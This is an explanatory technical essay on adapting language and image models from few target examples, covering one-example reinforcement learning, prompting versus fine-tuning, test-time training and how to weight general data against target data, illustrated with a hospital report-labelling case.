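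Higher targets required much longer programs. OLMo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph, to reach 78.4 per cent. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, levelled off on GSM8K only at about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all its weights at 16 bits each. The program that produced the last part of the gain was therefore more or less a new model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and Lambert by making the target score part of the definition, since a task can need only a short program for a fairly good score but a long one for a very good score. They answer Chen and colleagues by showing that retraining the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, so its failure is weak evidence about better methods. These replies are reasonable but make the hypothesis harder to refute, since the paper sets no limit on how long a "short" program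 may be. Its estimates are also all upper bounds on program length, because no procedure can compute the shortest program.

### The counting argument

Suppose the pretrained model has 1,000 candidate behaviours, all equally likely at the start, and exactly one is right. Suppose also that each target example favours the right behaviour over any rival by 2 nats. (A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms.) In other words, the right behaviour gives the example's correct output e², or about 7.4, times the probability that a rival gives it. If the examples are independent, their evidence multiplies, and after n examples the odds on the right behaviour against all 999 rivals together are

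e^(2n) / 999

After three examples the odds are 0.4 to 1, after four they are 3 to 1, and after five they are 22 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, nine examples give odds of 66 to 1. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a few examples can be enough to choose among very many.

The evidence per example matters much more. If each example provides 0.1 nats instead of 2, reaching the same odds takes 100 examples. Evidence that weak is plausible when the outputs are short or when the rivals give the right answer on most inputs.

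Fine-tuning does not do this calculation. Gradient descent can produce a behaviour that was not on the list, such as reciting the 40 reports, so the 22 to 1 figure describes what five examples would justify believing and does not predict the result of training on them.

The argument also has a hard limit. If two behaviours give the same output on every example, each example favours the right one by 0 nats, so the odds between them stay the same however many examples there are. Suppose the hospital uses 200 in-house codes that no outside text explains, and each labelled report explains one of them. Forty reports can explain at most 40 codes, and the model can only guess the other 160 if the reports don't imply what they mean. The learning curve is then a straight line, rising by one code per report, without the sudden jump seen in Je and Raffel's task. The exception is when the codes follow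 a pattern. If the first letter always stands for the body part, a few reports may reveal the rule, and the model can apply it to codes it has not seen.

### One example

The most extreme results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model is not shown a worked answer. It writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, this way on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems instead gave 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

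Most of the controls used a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail. Training on it brought the model to 72.8 per cent on MATH500 and 35.0 on average. The model could nearly solve this problem before training, giving the correct answer, 12.7, in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts. Training worked even though the answer key gave a slightly wrong value, 12.8, and it improved the model's algebra, geometry and number theory. One sail problem can hardly have taught all three, so the result fits the idea that training brought out an ability the model already had.

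"One example" understates what went into the result. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, so a full run used well over a million. Wang and colleagues ranked their problems by training on all 1,209, and they used test scores to choose which saved version of the model to report. The ranking probably mattered less than it seems, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. But n was well above one under the rule that it should count every labelled example that influenced a decision.

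In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a single training problem that would help across the sciences. They had strong language models write about 500 candidates mixing physics, chemistry and biology, then picked the one that drew on the most mathematical skills. It asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. After reinforcement learning on this problem, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.8 per cent over eight subject areas. It averaged 19.5 per cent after training on 8,000 mathematics problems and 25.0 per cent after training on a selected set of over a thousand. Training on one ordinary school algebra problem gave 29.2 per cent, so most of the benefit did not depend on specially designing the problem.

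The answer key for the DNA problem gives 2, but the right answer is 3. By the problem's own constants, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and the 30 bonds need 600. As with the sail problem, the model improved while training rewarded a wrong answer, so the model was unlikely to be learning the physics of the example.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. On a sample of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Li and colleagues report a score of 4.7 per cent before training on one problem and 38.4 after. On the full test, they report 30.3 before and 37.6 after. The scores after training are nearly the same, so the gains probably differ because of how they generated and scored the untrained model's answers. A 7-point gain from one problem is still surprising, but much less so than a 34-point gain.

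### One hundred examples and no training

*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) computes gradients on 100 examples to find which weight matrices probably contain harmful detail. It replaces one of those matrices with a simplified version that drops its smaller components, using the examples again to choose among candidate simplifications. The method never takes a gradient step, although the paper's title refers to "a single gradient step on 100 samples". It raised the accuracy of the language model GPT-J by an average of 9.2 points over eight datasets.

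The counting argument fits this case unusually well. GPT-J has 28 layers with two candidate matrices each, and the researchers considered nine degrees of compression and four ways of splitting a matrix. That makes about 2,000 possible edits, so choosing one takes about 11 bits. Every edit only removes information from the model, so the model must already have had the means to produce any correct answer it gave afterwards.

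The largest gain, on a set of logic questions, calls for caution, however. Accuracy rose from 37.1 to about 62 per cent, and in one variant to 62.9. RoBERTa, a different and much smaller model, also started at exactly 37.1, and 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100. The simplest explanation is that the questions have two possible answers and the edit switched the model from always giving one to always giving the other. On the other seven datasets, the average gain was 6.9 points, and on two of them the gain was a tenth of a point or nothing.

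### Uninformative rewards, leaked problems and the base model

If one example brings out a reasoning ability, the reward for correct reasoning should matter. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model for any answer in a form the checker could read, whether or not it was correct. Trained this way on the sail problem, the model reached 65.4 per cent on MATH500, a gain of 29.4 points, compared with 36.8 points with the normal reward. Averaged over six tests, the format reward produced two-thirds of the normal reward's gain.

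They then removed the reward and trained only with a term that makes outputs more varied. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4 per cent, but more of this training soon ruined it. About 40 per cent of the untrained model's responses to MATH500 ended in repetition, often without reaching an answer, which helps explain these results. Much of the improvement, then, came from getting the model to finish. The correctness reward accounts for the remaining gain of about 7 points on MATH500 and 6 on the average, which is harder to explain as formatting.

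Shao and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a larger scale in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but such rewards often produced no gains in models from other families.

One possible reason is that the test problems were in the Qwen models' training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. It could not do this with problems published after its release. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, performance improved steadily only when the rewards were accurate.

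The results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough check for leaked test problems. Qwen2.5-Math was released in September 2024. Training on the sail problem raised the small model's score from 6.7 to 15.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition held before the release, but only from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, held afterwards. The second gain is less than one extra problem out of 30. With so few problems, this only suggests a leak, and the 2025 problems may simply have been harder for the model. If problems did leak, the gains would still be real, but training would partly have brought out memory of the test, which would not help with unpublished inputs such as the hospital's private reports.

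The starting model also matters a great deal. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sail problem raised the six-test average only from 17.5 to 19.0, and the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8. Li and colleagues found a sharper contrast with OctoThinker, a Llama model given extra pretraining on long reasoning. Their DNA problem raised its MATH500 score from 8.6 to 14.0 per cent, while 8,000 mathematics problems raised it to 73.0. Training could produce the ability in that model, but one example did not bring it out.

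### What reinforcement learning changes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training raised the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 AIME problems.

They then let the untrained model write the answers, and replaced its next token with the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens this way recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of the gain alone.

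The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent came to about 250 borrowed tokens in each, and every one affected everything the model wrote after it. The borrowed tokens were mostly ordinary words, and no simple rule could replace them. When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at points where the trained one often did, its score fell to 4.5 per cent. Training had changed many small decisions that depended on context, not just the format of the responses.

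Whether those decisions amount to a new ability depends on what the untrained model can do with more attempts. Given 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. This suggests that training made correct solutions much more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve. Some of the successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would solve about 23 per cent of the problems in 256 attempts. Such luck inflates both models' scores and makes the untrained model's score weaker evidence of real ability.

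With tokens taken from the trained model, the untrained model solved 67.5 per cent, significantly more than the trained model itself. This may be because training had also made the trained model's answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning creates abilities, and their experiment can't settle the question. It also doesn't show how many examples are necessary, since they trained on thousands.

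### Four hard cases

Output format is the easiest thing to change with a few examples. The hospital wants a bare list of the findings present, and all 40 of its reports show that format. Its labelling conventions resemble format, but only some of the reports illustrate them. For example, only reports with a phrase like "cannot be excluded" can show how to label such findings. A model can therefore learn the layout of the list from a few reports and still label uncertain findings wrongly after 40.

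The 3,992-bit program improved French translation because the model had already learned French. Teaching it an unfamiliar language unrelated to any it has read would take far more information, since it would have to learn to match, for example, 5,000 words to 5,000 meanings. If the pairing is arbitrary, there are 5,000! possibilities, and specifying the right one takes about 54,000 bits, before any grammar. Forty sentences of 15 words contain at most 600 different words, so they omit at least 88 per cent of the vocabulary. A language that resembles one the model has read, as Afrikaans resembles Dutch, needs far fewer bits because most of the pairings are predictable.

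Fine-tuning a model on new medical facts can also make it less accurate on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of new facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-M model. They first checked which answers the pretrained model already knew, then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of these errors, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

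They argue that such examples train a model to state things its earlier knowledge doesn't support. A hospital that fine-tunes on reports about a drug licensed last month should therefore expect the model to learn about that drug slowly, and perhaps to make up more statements about other drugs. The experiment used thousands of examples, so the effect of 40 could be much smaller.

Reasoning skills are the hardest to classify as existing or new, because a model can already have a skill to some degree. OctoThinker's mathematical ability emerged after training on 8,000 problems but not after training on one. SmolLM3 needed a program about the size of its own weights to reach its best score on GSM8K. A useful measure for practitioners is how often the model gets the right answer over many attempts before fine-tuning.

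The hospital can measure this before training by having the model label each of the 40 reports 50 times and counting how often the correct list appears. If it appears once in 20 attempts, and guessing would almost never produce it, training has an existing ability to strengthen. If it never appears, the examples may have to teach the skill, and 40 are unlikely to be enough. Finding no correct lists is weaker evidence than finding some, because a different prompt might get a better result. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a worked solution into the prompt of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math model, its MATH500 score rose from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent without any training.

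## Training on the target examples, prompting with them or using them as a guide

The hospital can put its 40 labelled reports in the prompt as demonstrations, train the model on them, use them as a guide for choosing examples from the pool, make synthetic examples from them, or hold some back to decide when to stop training.

Prompting with examples, also called in-context learning, needs no training because it doesn't change the weights. However, the model has to reread all 4,700 words of the demonstrations with every new report, unless the software can store the processed prompt. Prompting is also easy to test, because the hospital can put 39 reports in the prompt, score the model on the remaining one, and repeat this for each report. The same test for fine-tuning would take 40 training runs.

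Fine-tuning takes extra computation at the start, but afterwards the prompt can be short. However, a model may memorise the reports it trains on, so its score on them is not an unbiased estimate of its score on new ones. The same is true of any report whose altered copies were in the training set.

Using the reports as a guide takes the most computation. LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, ranks pool examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of the target examples. Computing gradients for their whole pool took 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but the gradients can be reused for other tasks, and ranking the pool for a new task takes under a minute. Reports that only guide the selection are a somewhat better test than reports in the training set, but results on them are still biased, because the hospital picked its training data to lower the loss on those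 reports.

Holding back some reports to check the model leaves fewer for training. It also makes the result look better than it is, because picking the best of ten saved versions on only a few held-back reports partly rewards luck.

Researchers often use the same target examples for several purposes. Xia and colleagues used theirs to choose data from the pool, to pick which saved version of the model to test, and as demonstrations in the test prompts. They acknowledged that this reuse might bias the final scores, particularly for a test with nine target examples, but did not find that it affected their comparisons between methods.

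Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, recommend prequential evaluation, an old statistical technique that tests each example before training on it. After training the model on the first ten reports, the hospital would score its label for report 11, add that report to the training data, and go on to report 12. Every report is used once as a test before the model trains on it, and all 40 end up in training. The average score includes early predictions made after almost no training, so it tends to understate the final model's accuracy. It is better suited to comparing learning rates or numbers of training passes.

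### Training on the target examples alone

Xia and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps on only the target examples. They tested the models on TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages), with one target example per language; BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks), with three per task; and the MMLU exam, with five per subject. The table gives each model's score before and after training.

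| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA (9 examples) | 46.4 → 52.8 | 53.1 → 50.8 | 49.6 → 45.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (69) | 38.3 → 36.5 | 46.2 → 45.8 | 54.9 → 55.5 |
| MMLU (285) | 45.6 → 47.3 | 55.3 → 54.8 | 62.4 → 58.8 |

Training on the target examples helped in three of nine cases, and only one gain was larger than two points. Using the same examples to choose 5 per cent of the pool, then training on that data, gave a better score than training on the examples themselves in eight of the nine cases.

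The TydiQA results are noisy. Mistral's drop of 4.2 points is about one standard deviation across the three training runs. The results also don't show that nine examples are useless, because the test prompts already contained target examples and the training recipe was crude. With target examples in the prompts, the experiment measured what training adds to prompting. A training batch of 128 has room for all nine TydiQA examples, so the model saw each of them at least 100 times. The researchers then chose which version to test by its score on those same training examples, which can't detect overfitting.

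### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Bornschein and colleagues compared the methods more carefully on the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using three sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model. They also combined training with prompting, by training the model on prompts that contain other target examples as demonstrations and giving it demonstrations again when it is used. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

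| Model size (weights) | Target examples | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning. Adding another 120 didn't improve prompting but raised fine-tuning's score by 10 to 23 points. Combining the two was best throughout. The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting can vary, though. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the 9-billion-weight model scored 59.1 with 30 examples, slightly above prompting. The prompts also contained only examples, whereas a real user would normally describe the task as well.

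The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one task, the model receives a string of 20 zeros and ones and must answer "Even" or "Odd" at each digit. With 300 demonstrations in the prompt, the largest Gemma model got barely 2 per cent of the strings right. Fine-tuning reached 100 per cent with about 100 examples, and combining fine-tuning with prompting reached it with about 30. In translation from English into Kurdish, the combination was only marginally better than prompting, and in translation from low-resource languages into English, fine-tuning made the model slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model was mostly using translation skills from pretraining, which so few examples could hardly improve.

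The combination requires choosing which demonstrations to show during training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on translation, database queries and sentence parsing in several languages. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from closely related ones later. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations did worse on inputs with no close match, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. For the hospital, copying could mean listing a pleural effusion because a similar report had one. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations largely fixed both problems.

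Published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning conflict, which *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) attributes to unequal conditions. Some studies gave the two methods different models or different numbers of examples, and some fine-tuned for only one pass over the training data. At one extreme, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000, though with more examples fine-tuning kept improving and prompting got worse.

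Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same strings from invented languages, which have a grammar but no meaning, so the strings could not have appeared in pretraining. They then checked whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Across 18 open models, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting on the language the examples came from, and nearly all the models learned that language well through fine-tuning. Prompting worked much better in some models than in others, and its results changed with the symbols used to write the language. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original one.

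### Test-time training

Test-time training fine-tunes a model on one task's few examples, then discards the change after the model is used on that task. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, with ten examples per task. They used each example in turn as the question, with the other nine before it as demonstrations, and shuffled the order 40 times to get more training prompts. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task.

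Average accuracy was 40.9 per cent with no examples, 50.5 with ten demonstrations in the prompt, 51.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on the ten examples, and 57.8 after test-time training. Test-time training is close to the combination that did best for Bornschein and colleagues, so two groups using different models found that ten to 30 examples help more when a model trains on them in the form of prompts. A likely reason is that this training gives the model practice with demonstrations, which helps it use those in the final prompt.

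Test-time training raised accuracy by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and lowered it by at least as much on two others. The largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, included those on correctly closing sequences of brackets and picking a humorous edit of a name. Accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes step-by-step work, fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent.

The method also works on tables of data, where Gozeten et al. (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-Context Learners*, found that it cut the number of examples needed for classification by a factor of three to five. It seems less suited to teaching a model facts. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tried to write facts into the weights with gradient steps during use, but the model picked up their format while its reasoning broke down. If the hospital has a list of in-house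 codes, putting it in the prompt is safer than training on it.

The best-known results come from ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to seven worked examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. After Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on synthetic puzzles of the same kind, it solved 18.3 per cent of the public evaluation set. Test-time training, together with a vote over several transformed versions of each puzzle, raised this to 47.1 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) has since reported 94.5 per cent on the same generation of puzzles for a combination of different models.

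Part of the gain on ARC came from synthetic expansion, which makes extra training examples from the few real ones. Rotating or reflecting both grids, or swapping colours, gives a new example whose answer is still correct. When Akyürek and colleagues left these copies out of training, a 1-billion-weight model solved 16 fewer puzzles in a set of 80, a drop of 55 per cent. Few other tasks allow changes that are certain to keep the label correct. The researchers had no such changes for BIG-Bench Hard, and a language model asked to invent variants of the hospital's reports could easily get a convention like "cannot be excluded" wrong.

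A puzzle's examples can also guide a model without any training. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) chooses the way of running a frozen model that best reproduces the worked examples. With two or three examples per puzzle, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 42.9 per cent, and to 54.0 with a vote over 15 such choices.

### Few-shot image recognition

In image recognition, plain fine-tuning on the target examples does much better than in the experiments of Xia and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an embedding model for images and text, on nine datasets of birds, aircraft, satellite photographs and other subjects. With no examples, the model's accuracy averaged 56.3 per cent. The best earlier method that needed no extra labels for tuning reached 66.9 per cent with four images per class and 72.9 with 16. Fine-tuning the whole image encoder, the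 part that turns an image into an embedding, reached 69.7 and 76.3 on the same images. Liu and colleagues used the same training settings from the literature on every dataset, so they did not hold out any target examples for validation. Longer training did not lower test accuracy.

They then added general data, with a method called SWAT. For each class, it collects 500 images from the model's pretraining data whose captions mention the class or a synonym. Training has two stages:

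1. The encoder and a classifier train together on the collected images mixed with the target images. The classifier holds a list of weights for each class and uses them to score an embedding. Some training images are composites, with a patch of one image pasted into another.
2. The encoder stays frozen, and only the classifier trains again, this time on the target images alone.

The second stage retrains the classifier on the target images to correct for two problems with the collected images. Web captions mention some classes far more often than others, so a classifier trained on the collected images learns to favour the common ones. The collected images also differ in style from the target images. The target images have the right style and the same number per class, and a few are enough because the classifier is small. The gain was larger when the first stage used only collected images,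 where retraining raised accuracy on the rarest tenth of classes from 44.2 to 55.3 per cent. In the full method, it raised accuracy on those classes from 71.9 to 74.1 per cent and the overall average from 77.3 to 78.2 per cent.

Retraining the encoder as well as the classifier on the target images in the second stage did better than retraining only the classifier, reaching 79.6 per cent with 16 images per class.

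SWAT's average of 78.2 per cent is 1.9 points above fine-tuning on the target images alone, but only because accuracy on aircraft models rose from 42.7 to 62.4 per cent. Across the other eight datasets, SWAT was about 0.3 points worse on average. It lost seven points on textures, probably because web photographs show the named texture in only part of the picture. The variant with the retrained encoder gained about 1.5 points on these eight datasets, and ordinary SWAT gained about 0.9 points on them with four images per class.

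### Why the fields differ

The gain from fine-tuning looks larger for OpenCLIP than for a language model partly because their baselines differ. A language model can be given its target examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning has to improve on a baseline that already uses them. OpenCLIP can't take labelled images in a prompt, so its baseline uses only the class names, and fine-tuning is the first step that uses the examples.

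The image recognition tests also used more examples in total. Four images per class made 800 for the 200 bird species, whereas the nine TydiQA examples covered nine languages. The satellite dataset is a fairer comparison for the hospital because it has ten classes, which makes 40 training images. Fine-tuning on those 40 images raised accuracy from 51.1 to 81.6 per cent.

The type of label also matters. An image label is one choice from a short, fixed list, and Liu and colleagues could initialize their classifier with the embeddings of the class names, so it could classify some images correctly before training on any. The BIG-Bench Hard answers that Xia and colleagues used include written reasoning, and three examples per task show only a few of the steps a model might need. The hospital's lists of findings are somewhere between these two types.

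Distance from the pretraining data has a less simple effect. The satellite photographs were the easiest of the target images to tell apart from web images, yet 40 of them helped a great deal. In *Towards Effective Foundation Model Adaptation for Extreme Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three general image models on five images per class from four specialised fields. Average accuracy was 71.0 per cent on satellite images and 70.4 on crop diseases, but 52.8 on skin conditions and only 24.1 on chest X-rays, where guessing among the seven classes gives 14. Even these scores relied on further labelled target images, which the researchers used to choose among saved models. A model trained on photographs can already detect the differences in colour and texture between fields and forests, but the signs that separate one chest disease from another are faint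 and don't appear in everyday pictures.

Prompting also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In Maltese, a low-resource language, *MELABenchv1* (2025) found that large models prompted with one example did far worse than much smaller fine-tuned models on most tasks, although the smaller models had more target data to learn from. The hospital is in a better position because its reports are in medical English, which general language models have seen a lot of in pretraining. A good approach would be to start with the 40 reports in the prompt, then test whether training on them in the same format improves the prequential score.

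## When general data help a narrow target

The 40 reports come from the target distribution, but fine-tuning on a different 40 would have produced a noticeably different model. The resulting error is called variance, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. A model trained on 13,500 general examples from the pool would vary little with which examples the hospital drew, but it would have learned a somewhat different task. That error is bias, and more data from the same pool cannot reduce it. Adding pool data to target data helps when it reduces variance by more than it adds bias.

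### The weighted training loss

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, put both datasets into one objective. (The same three researchers later wrote *Train on Validation*.) With n target examples z, m pool examples x and a weight a between 0 and 1, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − a) · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + a · (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(θ, xⱼ)

At a = 0 the model learns from the target examples alone, and at a = 1 from the pool alone. Unweighted pooling combines the n target examples and m pool examples into one training set, which is equivalent to setting a = m/(n + m). For the hospital's 40 reports and 13,500 pool examples this is 0.997, so the reports make up 0.3 per cent of the objective. Other methods give each pool example its own weight, computed from a ratio of probabilities or tuned during training.

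Jain and colleagues calculate the exact effect of a for the simple problem of estimating d unknown averages at once. For example, these could be the average results of d blood tests among a hospital's patients, with a much larger set of results from another region as the pool. Each measurement has variance 1. The pool's true averages differ from the target's, and gap² is the sum of the squared differences.

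With squared distance as the loss, the best estimate is (1 − a) times the target examples' mean plus a times the pool's mean. The pool's mean is off by the gap, so it contributes a²·gap² to the expected squared error. The mean of n examples has variance 1/n for each of the d averages, which contributes (1 − a)²·d/n, and the pool's own sampling noise contributes a²·d/m. The two samples are independent, so these parts add up:

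error(a) = a²·gap² + d·(a²/m + (1 − a)²/n)

Write T = d/n for the error of the target examples alone and P = gap² + d/m for that of the pool alone. The error is then a²P + (1 − a)²T. Its slope, 2aP − 2(1 − a)T, is zero at

a* = T/(T + P), where the error is TP/(T + P)

The table shows a case with one average (d = 1), a squared gap of 0.04 and 10,000 pool examples. The pool alone gives an error of 0.040 in every row.

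| Target examples | Target alone | Unweighted pooling | Best weight on the pool | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.033 | 0.02 | 0.00098 |

With ten target examples, even careless pooling is much better than ignoring the pool. With 1,000, careless pooling multiplies the error by 33, and the best possible use of the pool improves the result by only 2 per cent.

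One can also express the value of the pool in target examples. Turning the formula for the best error upside down gives

1/error = n/d + 1/(gap² + d/m)

so the pool is worth d/(gap² + d/m) extra target examples. Here, 100 pool examples are worth 20 target examples and 10,000 are worth 24.9. No pool with this gap, however large, is worth more than d/gap² = 25.

The weight does not have to be exact. The error is symmetric around the best weight, a*, so any weight between 0 and 2a* gives a lower error than using the target examples alone. The upper limit is 0.77 with 40 target examples but only 0.05 with 1,000.

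### Stein's paradox

TP/(T + P) is smaller than T whatever the gap, so by this formula any pool gives some gain at the right weight, a*. Even mixing in the average rainfall of a distant city should improve an estimate of a blood test. But a* depends on the gap, which nobody knows.

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found that this need not be an obstacle. When there are at least three averages to estimate, a rule can compute the weight from the target examples themselves and still do better in expectation than their plain mean, for every possible set of true values. If D is the distance between the target examples' mean and some fixed point, the James–Stein rule moves the estimate towards that point with weight

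a = (d − 2)/(n·D²)

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied rules of this kind to predict baseball players' batting averages.

The number of averages matters because the weight depends on an estimate of the gap. The squared observed gap, D², overstates the true squared gap by d/n on average because the target mean is noisy. With many averages, the noise evens out and the overstatement is predictable. With one or two, the overstatement is unpredictable, and no rule can beat the plain mean for every true value.

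Suppose that the squared gap between the pool and the target is 0.04 for each average, that there are ten target examples, and that the pool is large enough for its mean to be effectively exact. With three averages, the total error is 0.30 using the target examples alone, 0.086 using the ideal weight, and 0.23 using the James–Stein rule, which achieves about a third of the possible gain. With 100 averages, the figures are 10, 2.9 and 3.0, so the rule achieves nearly all of the possible gain. With one or two averages, a pool can still help, but setting the weight requires either rough knowledge of the gap or further target examples. Jain and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which tests each candidate weight on target examples kept out of training.

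The guarantee covers only the total error. Some individual averages can get worse, just as the hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its accuracy on one rare finding fell.

The paradox is also less useful for fine-tuning than it sounds. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, a linear model with 500 coefficients learned from 1,000 target examples. The pool was irrelevant because its true coefficients were at right angles to the target's. Mixing it in still lowered the error, but the model had almost no penalty on large coefficients. By the standard formula, its error from target data alone would have been about 1.0, no better than always predicting zero, and a well-chosen ordinary penalty would have reduced it to about 0.4. Such a penalty can therefore provide much of the benefit of irrelevant data. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate and few steps has a similar effect because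 it keeps the model close to its pretrained weights.

### A scaling law for mixed data

For other models, Jain and colleagues propose an approximate law. Let T(n) now stand for the excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) after training on n target examples, P(m) for the excess error on the target after training on m pool examples, and G for the value that P(m) approaches as the pool grows. Then

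excess(a) ≈ a²G + [a²(P(m) − G)^(1/β) + (1 − a)²T(n)^(1/β)]^β

The exponent β describes how fast target data reduce the error, with T(n) proportional to n^(−β). When β = 1, the law reduces to the formula for averages. To use the law, one trains some models only on target data and others only on pool data, fits the two curves, and uses them to predict the error for any mixture.

Mixing in general data helps less when β is small. If an unlimited general pool alone does as well as the target examples alone, the best mixture at β = 1 halves the excess error, as doubling the number of target examples would. At β = 0.4, the best mixture cuts the excess error by 18 per cent, which is equivalent to having about 60 per cent more target examples.

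They tested the law on three kinds of real data. With film reviews from IMDB as the target and other reviews as the pool, the best weighting gave a lower error than either source alone, and the error at that weight fell whenever either dataset grew. With unweighted pooling, the error sometimes rose as they added pool data. For a simple classifier, the fitted G was 0.148 with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as the pool and 0.101 with book reviews from Goodreads, so the book reviews were the better pool even though the target was film reviews.

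In the image experiment, the target was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the pool was CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes. The law again predicted the results of training on mixed data well. But a network trained on 10,000 target pictures labeled the pool's pictures with the target's ten classes, so some of what the model learned from the pool came indirectly from target data.

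The third experiment predicted how soon cancer would progress from the activity of 500 genes, with 3,580 women as the target and 3,640 men as the pool. The plotted law follows the measurements, but the fitted values for the lowest achievable error and G are both 0.29. Together they imply that a model trained on unlimited data from men would have an error of 0.58 on women, which is worse than the 0.5 from random ordering, so at least one of the values is suspect.

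None of these experiments used only a handful of target examples. For the film reviews, Jain and colleagues had a validation set of 10,000 labelled target reviews. The models were also small, and none was a large language model.

### The domain-adaptation bound

An older line of theory asks how badly a classifier trained on one distribution can do on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for yes-or-no classifiers from a fixed class

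target error ≤ pool error + ½·divergence + λ

apart from a term for sampling noise. The divergence compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree on target inputs and on pool inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of pool error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is large when the two sources label the same inputs differently, as two hospitals might label "cannot be excluded".

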